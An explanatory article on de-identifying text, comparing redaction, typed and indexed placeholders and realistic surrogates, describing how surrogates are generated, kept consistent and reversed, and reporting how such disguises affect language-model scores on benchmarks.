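# Replacing sensitive details with realistic surrogates: effects on language-model reasoning and on privacy

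## What is the difference between redacting a detail and replacing it with a surrogate?

De-identification means removing or disguising the details in a document that reveal whom it describes. Hospitals do this to discharge letters, courts to judgments and financial firms to reports, so that outsiders can work with the text without learning who is in it. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for all three fields, including a program for Finnish legal texts and a web application for German financial and legal documents. The outside reader may be a researcher or a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarise and draft.

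Redaction removes a sensitive detail or covers it with a mark that doesn't reveal which person or thing it referred to. Surrogate replacement substitutes an invented, realistic value of the same kind, such as another surname for a surname. Placeholders, which are labels in brackets such as [NAME], fall between the two because they show what kind of detail was removed without supplying a false one. The examples below show an invented sentence in the style of a discharge letter, first in its original form and then in four altered versions.

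| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Dr. Lang admitted Martha Keller, 71, a retired ferry captain from Norden, with chest pain; two days later Dr. Brandt sent Keller home. |
| Blacked out | Dr. ████ admitted ████, ████, a retired ferry captain from ████, with chest pain; two days later Dr. ████ sent ████ home. |
| Typed placeholder | Dr. [PERSON] admitted [PERSON], [AGE], a retired ferry captain from [TOWN], with chest pain; two days later Dr. [PERSON] sent [PERSON] home. |
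| Indexed placeholder | Dr. [PERSON-1] admitted [PERSON-2], [AGE-1], a retired ferry captain from [TOWN-1], with chest pain; two days later Dr. [PERSON-3] sent [PERSON-2] home. |
| Realistic surrogate | Dr. Weiss admitted Helen Vogt, 69, a retired ferry captain from Aurich, with chest pain; two days later Dr. Kern sent Vogt home. |

### What each form keeps and loses

Black bars remove the most information. A reader still knows that a doctor admitted someone with chest pain, but cannot tell whether the same doctor discharged the patient, or even whether the patient discharged is the one admitted. The reader also cannot tell what kind of detail is missing. A bar before "a retired ferry captain" could hide an age, a nickname or a patient number. MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of hospital notes for research, similarly replaces each identifier found with exactly three underscores, according to PhysioNet,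 which distributes it.

Typed placeholders show what kind of detail was removed, but the three people in the sentence still share one label. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) gives an example from a widely used clinical corpus, where "Doctor Last Name" replaces a physician's surname. The category itself can also identify someone. HL7's *De-Identification Profile*, a guide from a health-data standards body, points out that PATIENT is a safe label for George Washington, but PRESIDENT may identify him as well as his name would.

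Placeholders also make the text less like ordinary prose, which some software cannot handle. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same documents, one with surrogates and one with typed placeholders at exactly the same positions. For each version, it measures how closely the output of a program that labels names and other entities matches that program's output on the original text. On German cardiology letters, the agreement was 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders, where 1 is perfect. The placeholder score is so low mostly because the program never recognises [PERSON] as a name, so it does not show that the letters had lost their medical meaning.

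Indexed placeholders restore the links between mentions of the same person or thing. With a numbered label for each person, a reader can tell that the patient who came in with chest pain is the one who went home, and that a different doctor signed the discharge. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) used this form, replacing every "London" in a document with the same numbered location label and giving "Berlin" the next number. The value itself is still missing. AGE-1 could stand for 71 or 21, and chest pain calls for different suspicions at those ages.

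The surrogate sentence reads like part of an ordinary letter. Readers can still tell who is who if the software gives the same original the same surrogate wherever it appears (a consistent mapping). However, the value is now false, and nothing in the text shows this. Replacing 71 with 69 probably does little harm, but other substitutions can do more. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to place patients from Spanish case reports in the right age group. Accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points when asterisks covered the values and by 14 to 23 points when a free software library drew random replacement ages, so for this task bad surrogates did more damage than redaction. With a commercial tool that picks its surrogates differently, accuracy moved by at most 2.4 points. Bao and colleagues work for the company that sells that tool.

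Place names also imply facts, such as whether a town is on the coast. Norden is on the North Sea coast and Aurich is inland, so replacing Norden with Aurich gives a ferry captain a slightly odd home. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, describe the same problem in a Swedish record where the surrogate place name, Kluk, is an unlikely destination for a skiing trip.

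Besides these five forms, Deußer and colleagues tested partial masking, which turns "London" into "Lo" followed by four asterisks, and fixed random strings such as "Xj92Lp", which distinguish entities without showing their type.

### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

Every version of the sentence still contains the words "retired ferry captain". *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,268 annotated judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, separates the details that matter for privacy into two classes. A direct identifier, such as a full name, mobile number or medical record number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as age, town or occupation, does so only in combination with others. In a commonly cited example from the US census, gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63%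 and 87% of the population.

Whether a detail is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier depends on the setting. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) notes that a date of birth, normally a quasi-identifier, can act as a direct identifier inside a small group. No list of quasi-identifiers can be complete. Pilán and colleagues include the number of a person's criminal convictions and the places the person has visited. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lists 18 types of detail, which Vakili and colleagues point out cover most direct identifiers but leave out many quasi-identifiers. Software that works from such a list will replace the name "Martha Keller" but leave the job "ferry captain" unchanged.

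### Detection and replacement fail separately

All four disguises require a program, called the detector, to find the sensitive details first. A second step then covers or replaces them. The two steps produce different kinds of mistakes.

A detector is judged mainly by its recall, which some papers call sensitivity, the share of sensitive details that it finds. Even a detector with high recall can fail to protect a patient, because one missed name may be enough to expose them. The detector that Deußer and colleagues used has a recall of just over 91%. If a detector with 91% recall misses each value independently, the chance that it misses at least one of 30 sensitive values in a document is 1 − 0.91³⁰, or about 94%. At 99% recall the chance is still about 26%. In practice misses cluster in difficult documents, which lowers these figures, but the measured rates for existing tools are still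 high. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, ran existing open tools over 1,000 synthetic Russian documents and 1,000 British ones, with 26 to 30 sensitive values per document on average. The best tool left at least one whole value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the British ones. Beskorovainyi's own program did so in 0.3% and 0.2%, but he had developed it on documents from the same generator, and he tested no real documents.

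A detector can also mark too much, which lowers its precision, the share of marked details that are sensitive. Vakili and colleagues describe a detector that mistakes the word "fracture" for an identifier, so an irrelevant substitute replaces a clinical finding. Raising recall tends to lower precision. When Maier and colleagues pooled the output of 13 detectors on the cardiology letters, the pooled detectors missed only one of 2,800 mentions of people, but they also marked about 13% of the ordinary words. On a collection of company e-mails, they marked more than a third of them.

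The form of replacement affects how visible the detector's errors are. If the detector misses the second "Keller", the name stands out among the black bars or labels. In the surrogate version, a reader sees "Dr. Kern sent Keller home" and may assume that Keller is also an invented name, an effect researchers call hiding in plain sight. Surrogates can also hide over-marking, where the detector marks a word that isn't sensitive. If it marks "fracture", a black bar at least shows that something is missing. Replacing the word with a surname produces nonsense, and replacing it with a plausible but wrong medical term produces a false record.

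Replacement can go wrong even when every sensitive detail is detected. Maier and colleagues count three kinds of replacement error separately from detection errors. A *collision* gives two people the same surrogate, *fragmentation* gives one person several surrogates within a document, and *drift* changes a person's surrogate from one document to the next. Their matching rule ignores titles and capital letters, so it treats "Dr. Weber" and "weber" as one person, but it does not connect "Weber" with "Kay Weber". Even if every name in the discharge letter were detected, this rule would turn "Martha Keller" and "Keller" into two different patients.

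Bao and colleagues separate the steps in another way. They first report coverage, the share of sensitive details that the commercial tool changed at all, which was 77.8% on a set of English clinical queries and 52.2% on the Spanish case reports. They then judge the surrogates only where the tool made a replacement. Otherwise, a study can wrongly count names the tool missed as failures of the surrogates, or count unchanged text as evidence that the surrogates work.

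### Two uses: releasing documents and disguising prompts

The older use of these methods is to release a collection of documents for research. A hospital de-identifies thousands of notes once and shares them with researchers, who never need the real values back. MIMIC-IV-Note replaced sensitive details with underscores. Bao and colleagues note that other medical collections used realistic surrogates, including i2b2/UTHealth 2014 in English and MEDDOCAN in Spanish. An institution may also disguise text before training its own model on it, because language models memorise parts of their training data. Vakili and colleagues did this with records from a Swedish university hospital. An institution can't control text after releasing it, so the disguise has to hold against any later reader.

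The newer use is to disguise a prompt, the text that someone sends to an outside model. Suppose a doctor wants a commercial service to summarize the discharge letter. A program on the doctor's computer finds the sensitive details, replaces them, and stores a table that pairs each original with its substitute. It sends only the disguised text to the service. When the answer contains "Vogt", the program looks it up in the table and changes it back to "Keller". Beskorovainyi does this with placeholders. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, does it with surrogates, and argues that a user who sends placeholders and asks for a letter will get one addressed to "[PERSON]". His program also keeps two histories of the conversation, so that real values from an earlier message are not sent with the next one.

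Some forms of redaction cannot be used if the original values must be restored in the answer. In the blacked-out and typed versions, the program cannot know whether a given mark stood for Lang, Keller or Brandt. Indexed placeholders and distinct surrogates can be reversed, though imperfectly. Beskorovainyi's program restored at least 99% of its placeholders in British English but only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian, mainly because it produced wrong grammatical forms of surnames. Surrogates can also affect what the model infers. A model that reads the surrogate age "69" may write that the patient turns seventy next year, which a table of substitutes cannot correct.

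### "Pseudonymisation" has several meanings

The literature has no settled terms for these methods. *Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP* (2025) reserves "pseudonymised" for text that still looks realistic. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques for AI, applies the word to synthetic values, placeholders and pseudonyms alike, and *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) uses it just as broadly. The experiments described above also differ in their terms, as follows.

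| Study | The authors' term | What they put in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Vakili and colleagues | pseudonymization | realistic surrogates |
| Maier and colleagues | pseudonymisation | realistic surrogates, with typed placeholders for comparison |
| Deußer and colleagues, 2026 | pseudonymization | indexed placeholders |
| Beskorovainyi | reversible pseudonymisation | indexed placeholders |
| Jathanna | surrogate substitution; "redaction" for the alternative | realistic surrogates; typed placeholders |
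| Bao and colleagues | structure-preserving de-identification; "redaction" for the alternative | realistic surrogates; asterisks |

The law does not settle the difference between redaction and replacement. The EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, quotes the definition of pseudonymisation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That definition depends on whether someone needs additional information, kept separately, to link the data to a person. A number, a label and a false name can all meet that test, and the data remain personal data in each case. Standards bodies also differ. HL7's *De-Identification Handbook* finds that the board's interpretation, which includes quasi-identifiers, conflicts with narrower ones from ISO and NIST.

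Studies use "pseudonymisation" for both numbered labels and realistic surrogates. Deußer and colleagues report that pseudonymisation clearly beats redaction, but the pseudonymisation they tested used numbered labels, so a hospital choosing software can't take the result as support for false names. Vakili and colleagues found no loss from training on pseudonymised records, but they tested surrogates, not placeholders. It is therefore safer to check an example of the altered text than to rely on the term.

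Each of these substitutions needs two separate checks, one for whether a model still reaches the right answer from the altered text and one for whether someone can still identify the person. A model would probably give much the same advice about Helen Vogt, 69, as about Martha Keller, 71. But the letter still describes a retired ferry captain who spent two days in hospital with chest pain, and a neighbour who knows of one could identify her without the name.

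## How are coherent surrogates made, kept consistent and reversed?

A program that replaces the name "Martha Keller" with "Helen Vogt" works in five steps. A detector marks the name and gives it a type, such as "patient". The program then normalises the marked text, so that "Dr. Lang" and "lang" count as one value. It looks up the surrogate it used before for that value, or derives a new one, and writes it into the document. If the document is going to an outside model, the program finally restores the originals in the model's answer.

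In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) take one sentence through the first four steps with software they wrote for hospital notes at Stanford. In the original sentence, Dr. Jane Doe sees John Smith on 15 March 2023 and a follow-up call takes place on 29 March. The software saves the detector's findings before it changes any text, so a reviewer can check them. In the altered sentence, Dr. Worthy Polk sees Flynn Singleton on 25 March and the call takes place on 8 April. The record number 15851368 becomes 15068153.

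Replacing "Smith" with "Singleton" shifts all the text after it by four characters. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, therefore replace the last detail in the document first and work backwards, so that the positions the detector recorded for earlier details stay correct.

### Random values and keyed choices

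The simplest way to choose a surrogate is to draw a random value of the same type. Faker, a free software library, generates names, addresses and phone numbers this way. Drawing a new value at every mention would make the surrogates inconsistent, so Sadani and Kumar store each surrogate with the lowercased original and its type. The stored table is sensitive because it links the surrogates to the real details.

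A program can keep surrogates consistent without the table by deriving each one from a keyed digest of the original text. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a long number that looks random, and the same text always gives the same number. HMAC-SHA256 adds a secret key, so only someone with the key can reproduce the number. To choose a surname, the program divides the number by the length of its surname list and uses the remainder as a position. With a list of 1,000 surnames, a number ending in 417 always picks entry 417.

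Maier and colleagues chose their surrogates with HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash function. TIDE 2.0 uses a similar keyed calculation and a list of 2,276 entries for each part of a name. Without a key, anyone could run a phone book through the function and see which surrogate each name produces. An attacker who obtains the key can do the same, and changing it afterwards protects only later releases. A hospital can use a different key for each study so that nobody can match surrogates between studies. Within a study, each patient keeps the same surrogate, so an attacker can follow a patient as a researcher does.

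### One date shift for each patient

TIDE 2.0 moves every date in a patient's record by the same number of days, because random dates would scramble the order of treatment. It calculates the shift, between 3 and 180 days forwards or backwards, from a digest of the key and the patient's identifier. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, released 1,381 real clinical notes treated in the same way, with shifts of 3 to 90 days.

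Suppose Martha Keller has two notes, dated 3 and 12 March, and her dates are shifted forward by 37 days. The notes now carry the dates 9 and 18 April, still nine days apart, so a reader can see how soon she came back. The shift can also be reversed for dates that were in neither note. If a model reads the disguised notes and suggests a check-up on 2 May, two weeks after the second visit, subtracting 37 days gives 26 March, two weeks after the real second visit.

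Shifting dates by 37 days, or five weeks and two days, changes the weekday, so a Monday admission becomes a Wednesday one. Another patient's dates move by a different amount, so the notes no longer show that the two were on the ward on the same day. In a test of TIDE 2.0 on 2,000 synthetic cases, the interval between dates stayed exactly the same every time, as it must when both dates move by the same amount. Its developers did not test whether a medical study would reach the same result from the shifted notes.

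### Two spellings of one doctor's name

Suppose Keller's first note names "Dr. Anna Lang" and the second "Dr. A. Lang". Maier and colleagues' matching rule reduces these to "anna lang" and "a lang", which give unrelated digests. The surrogate might then be Dr. Weiss in the first note and Dr. Hofer in the second, and a reader would conclude that two doctors had treated Keller.

Drift occurs when one person or organisation has different surrogates in different notes. The same error within a single note is called fragmentation. A collision is the opposite error, in which two people or organisations share one surrogate.

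Maier and colleagues measured these errors in the Enron e-mails, a collection of real company messages, and in German cardiology letters. In the e-mails, drift reached 37.7% for people and 48.6% for organisations, and 17.3% of organisation surrogates collided. In the German letters, drift for people was only 5.0%. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers had inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified, and the inserted names had fewer natural variants. Hospital notes in which doctors abbreviate each other's names may have drift rates closer to those in the e-mails. Maier and colleagues add that a rule that reduced drift would cause more collisions.

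TIDE 2.0 handles each part of a name separately, so "Lang" should get the same new surname in both notes, even though "Anna" and "A." get different first names. However, every other Lang in the hospital gets that surname too. Unrelated names can also get the same surrogate by chance, because the list is short. Posada and colleagues found collisions among 0.4% of 2,000 invented full names and 3.3% of 20,000. The risk is higher for surnames alone. If the program draws evenly from 2,276 entries, 57 different surnames give an even chance that two share a surrogate.

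Beskorovainyi's program, which uses numbered placeholders, compares surnames, first names, initials and gender to determine whether two mentions refer to the same person. An ambiguous mention gets its own placeholder. An earlier version merged people who shared a surname, so a landlord and a tenant became one party to a contract and the restored text could name the wrong one. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because a user is unlikely to notice the error.

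### Encrypting names and adding noise to numbers

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, choose the method according to what the model needs from each detail. A model can draft a letter about a credit card using any realistic card number, but it needs to know roughly how large a salary is to give advice on saving. Their program therefore encrypts details for which only the format matters, including names, phone numbers and account numbers, and adds random noise to ages and amounts of money.

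Format-preserving encryption turns a value into another value of the same format, whereas ordinary encryption would turn a name into a meaningless string. The encryption function takes a secret key K, a format N and a value x. The format is a finite set that contains x, such as all nine-digit numbers. The function returns a value from the same set, y = E(K, N, x). Under any one key, no two originals produce the same result, so decryption always recovers the original, x = D(K, N, y). Someone without the key should learn only the format.

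To encrypt names, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues number 1,000 first names and 1,000 last names from 000 to 999. If Martha is 042 and Keller is 517, the full name becomes 042517. Encryption might turn this into 803126, which the program writes as first name 803 and last name 126. A surname by itself is paired with a default first name, so "Keller" becomes a different six-digit number from "Martha Keller" and receives an unrelated surname, which is another case of fragmentation. A name missing from the lists replaces the last entry, so the program would have to store that name, or have the original prompt again, to restore it.

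Prϵϵmpt and TIDE 2.0 both encrypt with the FF3 algorithm, but cryptographers have found practical attacks on it when the set of possible values is small. The current draft of the US standard no longer includes FF3. To reduce the danger, TIDE 2.0 pads short numbers to six digits before encrypting them, then cuts the result back to the original length. Because of the cutting, 35% to 37% of numbers with three to five digits shared a surrogate with another number. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot hide a country, because there are only about 195.

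For ages and amounts, the noise satisfies a condition that mathematicians call metric local differential privacy. Let M be the program that randomises a value, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two possible originals, such as the difference between two ages in years. M satisfies the condition with privacy parameter ε if, for all originals x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

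With ε = 1, any output is at most 2.7 times as likely for a patient of 71 as for one of 70. Someone who sees the altered age therefore cannot be confident whether the patient is 70 or 71. For ages 71 and 21 the limit is e⁵⁰, too high to have any practical effect. As intended, the noise hides the exact age but not whether the patient is young or old.

To meet the condition, the program picks each output i with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|x−i|/2), so nearby values are more likely. In their translation tests, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used ε = 1 and ages from 10 to 99. For a patient of 71, this leaves the age unchanged about 24% of the time and within five years of the truth about 94% of the time. If a prompt contains several such numbers, the program divides ε among them, so each one becomes noisier.

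Adding noise separately to linked numbers can make them contradict each other. If someone earns $1,000 a month and $12,000 a year, the program can add noise to the monthly figure only and multiply the result by twelve, but the user or a domain expert has to tell it that the numbers are linked. Places can be linked too, so replacing Paris in "Paris is the capital of France" requires replacing France as well.

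Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also state a guarantee for the whole prompt. In their setup, an attacker submits two prompts with the same structure, receives the disguised version of one and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. The published upper limit on this advantage is e^(lε) plus a negligible term, where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts. This limit is never below 1, so it rules nothing out, and the protection of numbers depends on the inequality above. Neither the limit nor the inequality covers a detail that the detector misses, or a sentence that is sensitive as a whole, such as one about a neighbour's abusive marriage.

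Their experiments suggest that format matters. GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions about facts in short documents when the replacements kept the original format. It answered 71% correctly when ordinary encryption turned the details into random strings, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as a postcode with too many digits. Translations of sentences with encrypted names were almost as good as translations of the originals. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a BLEU score of 0.278 for English-to-German translation with encrypted names and 0.287 with the original names. BLEU measures similarity to a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1.

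Noise affected calculations more, as expected, because it changes the numbers. On questions about company financial reports, GPT-4o's median error was 40% at ε = 0.1, 4.1% at ε = 1 and 2.4% at ε = 2, compared with zero on the unaltered reports. At every noise level, a quarter of the answers differed by about 99% or more from the answer to the unaltered question. Noise may not be the main cause of these large differences, because some questions were ambiguous and GPT-4o was also far off on a quarter of the unaltered ones.

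### Letting a language model write the surrogate

Unlike Faker and keyed lists, a masked language model uses the sentence around a detail to choose a replacement, because it is trained to predict hidden words from the words on either side. Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization*, hide each sensitive detail in a court judgment and use such a model to fill the gap. The model is small enough for a court or hospital to run on its own computers.

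An unmodified masked model fills each gap with one word or word fragment, but names and dates often contain several. Madaan and colleagues compared two simple workarounds with two models whose vocabulary they had extended with whole phrases. For each of 300 sentences, five raters in legal occupations picked the best and worst of the four replacements. The table shows how often the raters picked each method and what each method put in place of "23 October 1996".

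| How the model fills the gap | Replacement for the date | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three word fragments | "1- date" | 19.6% | 26.2% |
| As many fragments as the original | "1- date" | 19.2% | 33.8% |
| Common noun phrases from Wikipedia | "Michaelmas" | 27.2% | 22.2% |
| Phrases from Wikipedia that the detector marks as sensitive | "30 June" | 34.0% | 17.8% |

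The last method, which Madaan and colleagues propose, did best on both counts. The raters often disagreed about the exact choice. Their agreement was 0.20 on the best method and 0.25 on the worst, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings only rank the four methods against each other. Even the best-rated method left out the year in one sentence and produced "the Czech and Regional Governments" in another. Four of the researchers separately checked 40 sentences for signs of the original value. They judged every replacement safe except 10% of those that copied the original's length. Madaan and colleagues also trained summarising models on the altered judgments.

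The model chooses each surrogate from context, so it can replace two mentions of the same person with different surrogates. A program that needs consistent surrogates has to store the first one and reuse it.

Sadani and Kumar use a generative model instead, one small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Its prompt contains three worked examples, each pairing a real value with a fake one, followed by the value to replace. When the three examples were always the same, the model often copied one of them. It replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", the fake name from the first example, which would have made three patients look like one person. It also replaced a Chinese address with one in Boston.

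The model is heavily compressed, storing each weight in one bit. To test whether compression caused its mistakes, Sadani and Kumar tried a slightly less compressed version, which made identical mistakes on five test prompts. They conclude that the prompt was the cause. This is weak evidence against compression, though, because both versions are extremely compressed and Sadani and Kumar did not report a test of the uncompressed model.

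Changing the prompt helped. The program now guesses the language of each value, takes a pool of four to eight examples in that language, and uses a digest of the value to pick three. The German name Müller-Schulz became Anna Becker instead of Alice Johnson. Sadani and Kumar report that all 482 calls to the model succeeded, but their check rejects only empty answers, stray punctuation and copies of the original, so "Alice Johnson" would have passed. They acknowledge that the model still copies from the small pool of examples.

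This lack of variety made the small model's surrogates less useful as training data. Sadani and Kumar trained programs on 160 altered English documents to find personal details, then tested them on 40 unaltered ones. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Training on the original documents instead gave 0.908. Faker's surrogates gave 0.506, a mixture in which the small model wrote the names, addresses and dates gave 0.346, and placeholders gave zero. The small model's text was more natural than Faker's by an automatic measure, but the model took about 41 seconds per document, compared with 1.6 for Faker.

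### Restoring the originals

What the program has to keep in order to restore a detail depends on how it chose the surrogate.

| Method | What restoration needs |
|---|---|
| Random draw, or a surrogate written by a model | A stored table of originals and surrogates |
| Keyed choice from a list | A stored table, because nobody can run the digest backwards |
| Date shift | The key and the patient's identifier |
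| Format-preserving encryption | The key |
| Random noise | A stored table; Prϵϵmpt leaves the altered number in the answer |

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prefer encryption because the program can delete everything except the key after each use. The user can then restore answers in any order, and no list of real names stays on the computer. However, the program also has no list of surrogates to search for in the answer, so it runs the detector again and decrypts every name it finds, including names that the model introduced. If the model mentions a famous surgeon, for example, the program replaces the surgeon's name with an unrelated one, unless the user supplies the original prompt for comparison.

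Their encryption of money also made detection in the answer harder. For example, it turned 6.07 into 7728491.89, which the detector had trouble recognising as an amount. In the translation tests they avoided these problems by looking up the surrogates for names and money directly, so the good translation scores do not show that restoration with the key alone works. In questions about summaries of books and films, answers based on encrypted names had a similarity of 0.934 to the answers based on the original text when the program restored the names, but only 0.523 when it did not.

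Beskorovainyi's benchmark of October 2026 measures how often placeholders survive processing by a model. Two open models each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 synthetic documents in Russian and 190 in British English, producing 760 answers per language. In the 760 English answers, the models altered 65 placeholders, for example by dropping a bracket, but his program still restored all of them. Only one placeholder counted as a failure, and a manual check traced it to the scoring.

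In Russian, with the worse of the two models, the program restored about 98.9% of all placeholders correctly, but only 94.6% of names. About a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name. The ending of a Russian name depends on its role in the sentence, so the program has to produce the right form. Beskorovainyi checked 289 failures by hand. In 188 of them the program had produced a wrong form of the surname, such as the plural "Kharitony" for Kharitonov, and in 82 it had stored the name wrongly. Realistic surrogates would probably cause a similar problem, because a model writing Russian would change the ending of the invented name, and the program would have to recognise every form.

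The form of the placeholder and the instructions to the model also affect whether the original values can be restored. Another Russian tool in the benchmark uses longer tags that resemble web-page code. With that tool's own instructions, one model left out the tags entirely in 25 of 40 answers, so no program could restore the values. With shorter instructions, the other model wrote 29 tags in one answer without the closing slash. The tool's own software restored none of them, but a more tolerant program restored all 29.

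Models also invent placeholders. One of the two models wrote 85 in its Russian answers and 21 in its English ones, often a label such as [ORG_2] for an organisation that the document never named. The user can see these in the finished letter and tell that something is wrong, whereas an invented name among realistic surrogates would look like any other name. Beskorovainyi's success rates leave out invented placeholders, and his scoring does not check whether each value returned to the right place.

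## Do language models reason as well over disguised text?

Disguising text can lead a model to a wrong answer, even if a program then restores every name correctly. Researchers measure this effect by giving a model the same questions in their original and disguised wording and comparing the scores. In the largest such test, which used indexed placeholders, scores fell slightly on most kinds of question but collapsed on questions about retrieved documents. Fewer tests have used realistic surrogates, and their results are mixed.

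### Indexed placeholders on eleven benchmarks

Deußer and colleagues took 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, on subjects including school science, medicine, translation, common sense and reasoning puzzles. They left out coding and mathematics because those questions rarely contain personal details. Their software replaced names, places, products and amounts with indexed placeholders in the questions and any accompanying worked examples. Five models released in 2024 then answered both versions. A program put the original values back into the answers before they were marked.

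The table gives results for five of the benchmarks. Each cell shows the score on the original text, then the score on the disguised text, where 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Teuken-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (questions about retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.53 → 0.31 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
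| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| MuSR (puzzles with several reasoning steps) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.45 → 0.51 |

The models lost far more on RGB than on any other benchmark. RGB gives the model a question and a set of documents, some irrelevant, and the model has to find and combine the facts that answer it. GPT-4o mini answered four questions in five correctly with the original text and fewer than one in three with the disguised text. The models lost 3 to 7 points on MedQA and 3 to 10 on MMLU-Pro. No model lost more than 5 points on any of the six benchmarks missing from the table.

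The number of placeholders does not explain the difference. An average RGB question contains 79 sensitive details and an average MuSR question 67, yet scores on MuSR hardly moved. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between how far scores fell and the number of details or the length of the text. The difference may come from what the details refer to, though they did not test this. The people in a MuSR puzzle are invented, so a label works as well as a name. RGB's documents refer to about 35 different people, places and things per question, compared with 9 in MuSR, and the model has to match them across documents. It could not do so if the software gave one person two labels.

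Four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA, Llama by 8 points. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names trigger wrong associations memorised in training, and that hiding the names prevents this. GPT-4o mini's score fell by a point, although they describe the gain as consistent across all five models. With 500 questions, a score near 0.7 has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. Using the same questions for the original and disguised text makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but differences of a point or two are still too small to interpret.

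They also conclude that stronger models' scores drop more. Qwen, the strongest on average, lost a mean of 6.9 points across the eleven benchmarks, and Teuken, the weakest, lost 2.3. But RGB accounts for more than half of Qwen's loss. Without it, the average loss is 3.2 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Teuken. Teuken had also scored only 0.00 and 0.01 on two benchmarks with the original text, so those scores could barely fall.

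### How the answers go wrong

One school science question asks what happens in a solar eclipse. The correct option is that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun, and the model chose it when given the original text. After the software replaced "Earth" with LOC-1 and "Sun" with LOC-2, the model chose the option that LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2. The question was still answerable, because the correct option describes a solar eclipse whichever label stands for the Earth, and the other options are wrong either way.

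In another question, the euro traded at $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and the model has to say what happened to its value. When labels replace the two prices, the answer can't be determined. The model did not point out that the figures were missing. It wrote that a euro now cost more dollars, which was true but could only have been a guess, and then concluded that the euro had lost value.

A third question asks which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. When "Europe" was replaced with LOC-4, the model answered "country name", a label it had made up that matched nothing in the stored table.

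None of the details hidden in these examples, such as the Sun and a public exchange rate, identifies a person, so a hospital or bank would have no reason to hide them. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from a detector that marks too much, and hiding only personal details would probably do less damage to exam questions like these. But real records contain many more personal details than exam questions, and the benchmarks do not measure how large the loss would be there.

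The published examples also contain marking errors. In a question about a Mars rover, the model gave the same correct answer to both versions, but the marking program expected a particular format and gave zero for the original and full marks for the disguised one. In a medical question about infertility, the listed correct answer is C, yet the model received full marks for answering A to the disguised version. Both errors favour the disguised text. Two examples cannot show how common such errors are, but they are another reason to be cautious about small differences in scores.

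The infertility question contains a third oddity. The software replaced "his wife" with a realistic surrogate, the invented name "Azalea Kahler", although the test was meant to contain only labels. The question then described the patient and Azalea Kahler as trying to have a child. The reader can guess the relationship from the context, but the text no longer states it, and the model might have needed that fact.

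### Keeping people apart matters more than hiding less

Deußer and colleagues then compared five ways of disguising text, using GPT-4o mini on MedQA, MuSR and RGB. On MuSR, the model scored 0.70 with indexed placeholders, 0.58 with typed placeholders and 0.52 with one generic mark for everything. Its score on the original text was 0.73 in this comparison and 0.70 in their main results. Depending on which of these is the baseline, the model lost at most 3 points with indexed placeholders but 12 to 21 points when different people shared a label, because it cannot follow who did what if every character in a puzzle is [PERSON].

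Two other disguises also kept different details distinguishable. Fixed random strings did about as well as indexed placeholders or slightly worse. Partial masking, which leaves the first letters visible, did well on MedQA and MuSR, but its scores fell sharply on RGB.

They also tried warning the model. A short note at the top of the prompt said that the text was anonymised and some context might be missing, and a longer note added that all sensitive entities had been removed. Neither changed the scores noticeably. However, neither note explained the labels, such as the fact that LOC-1 always meant the same place. The longer note was also misleading, because the software had replaced the details with labels instead of removing them. A proper explanation of the labels might still help.

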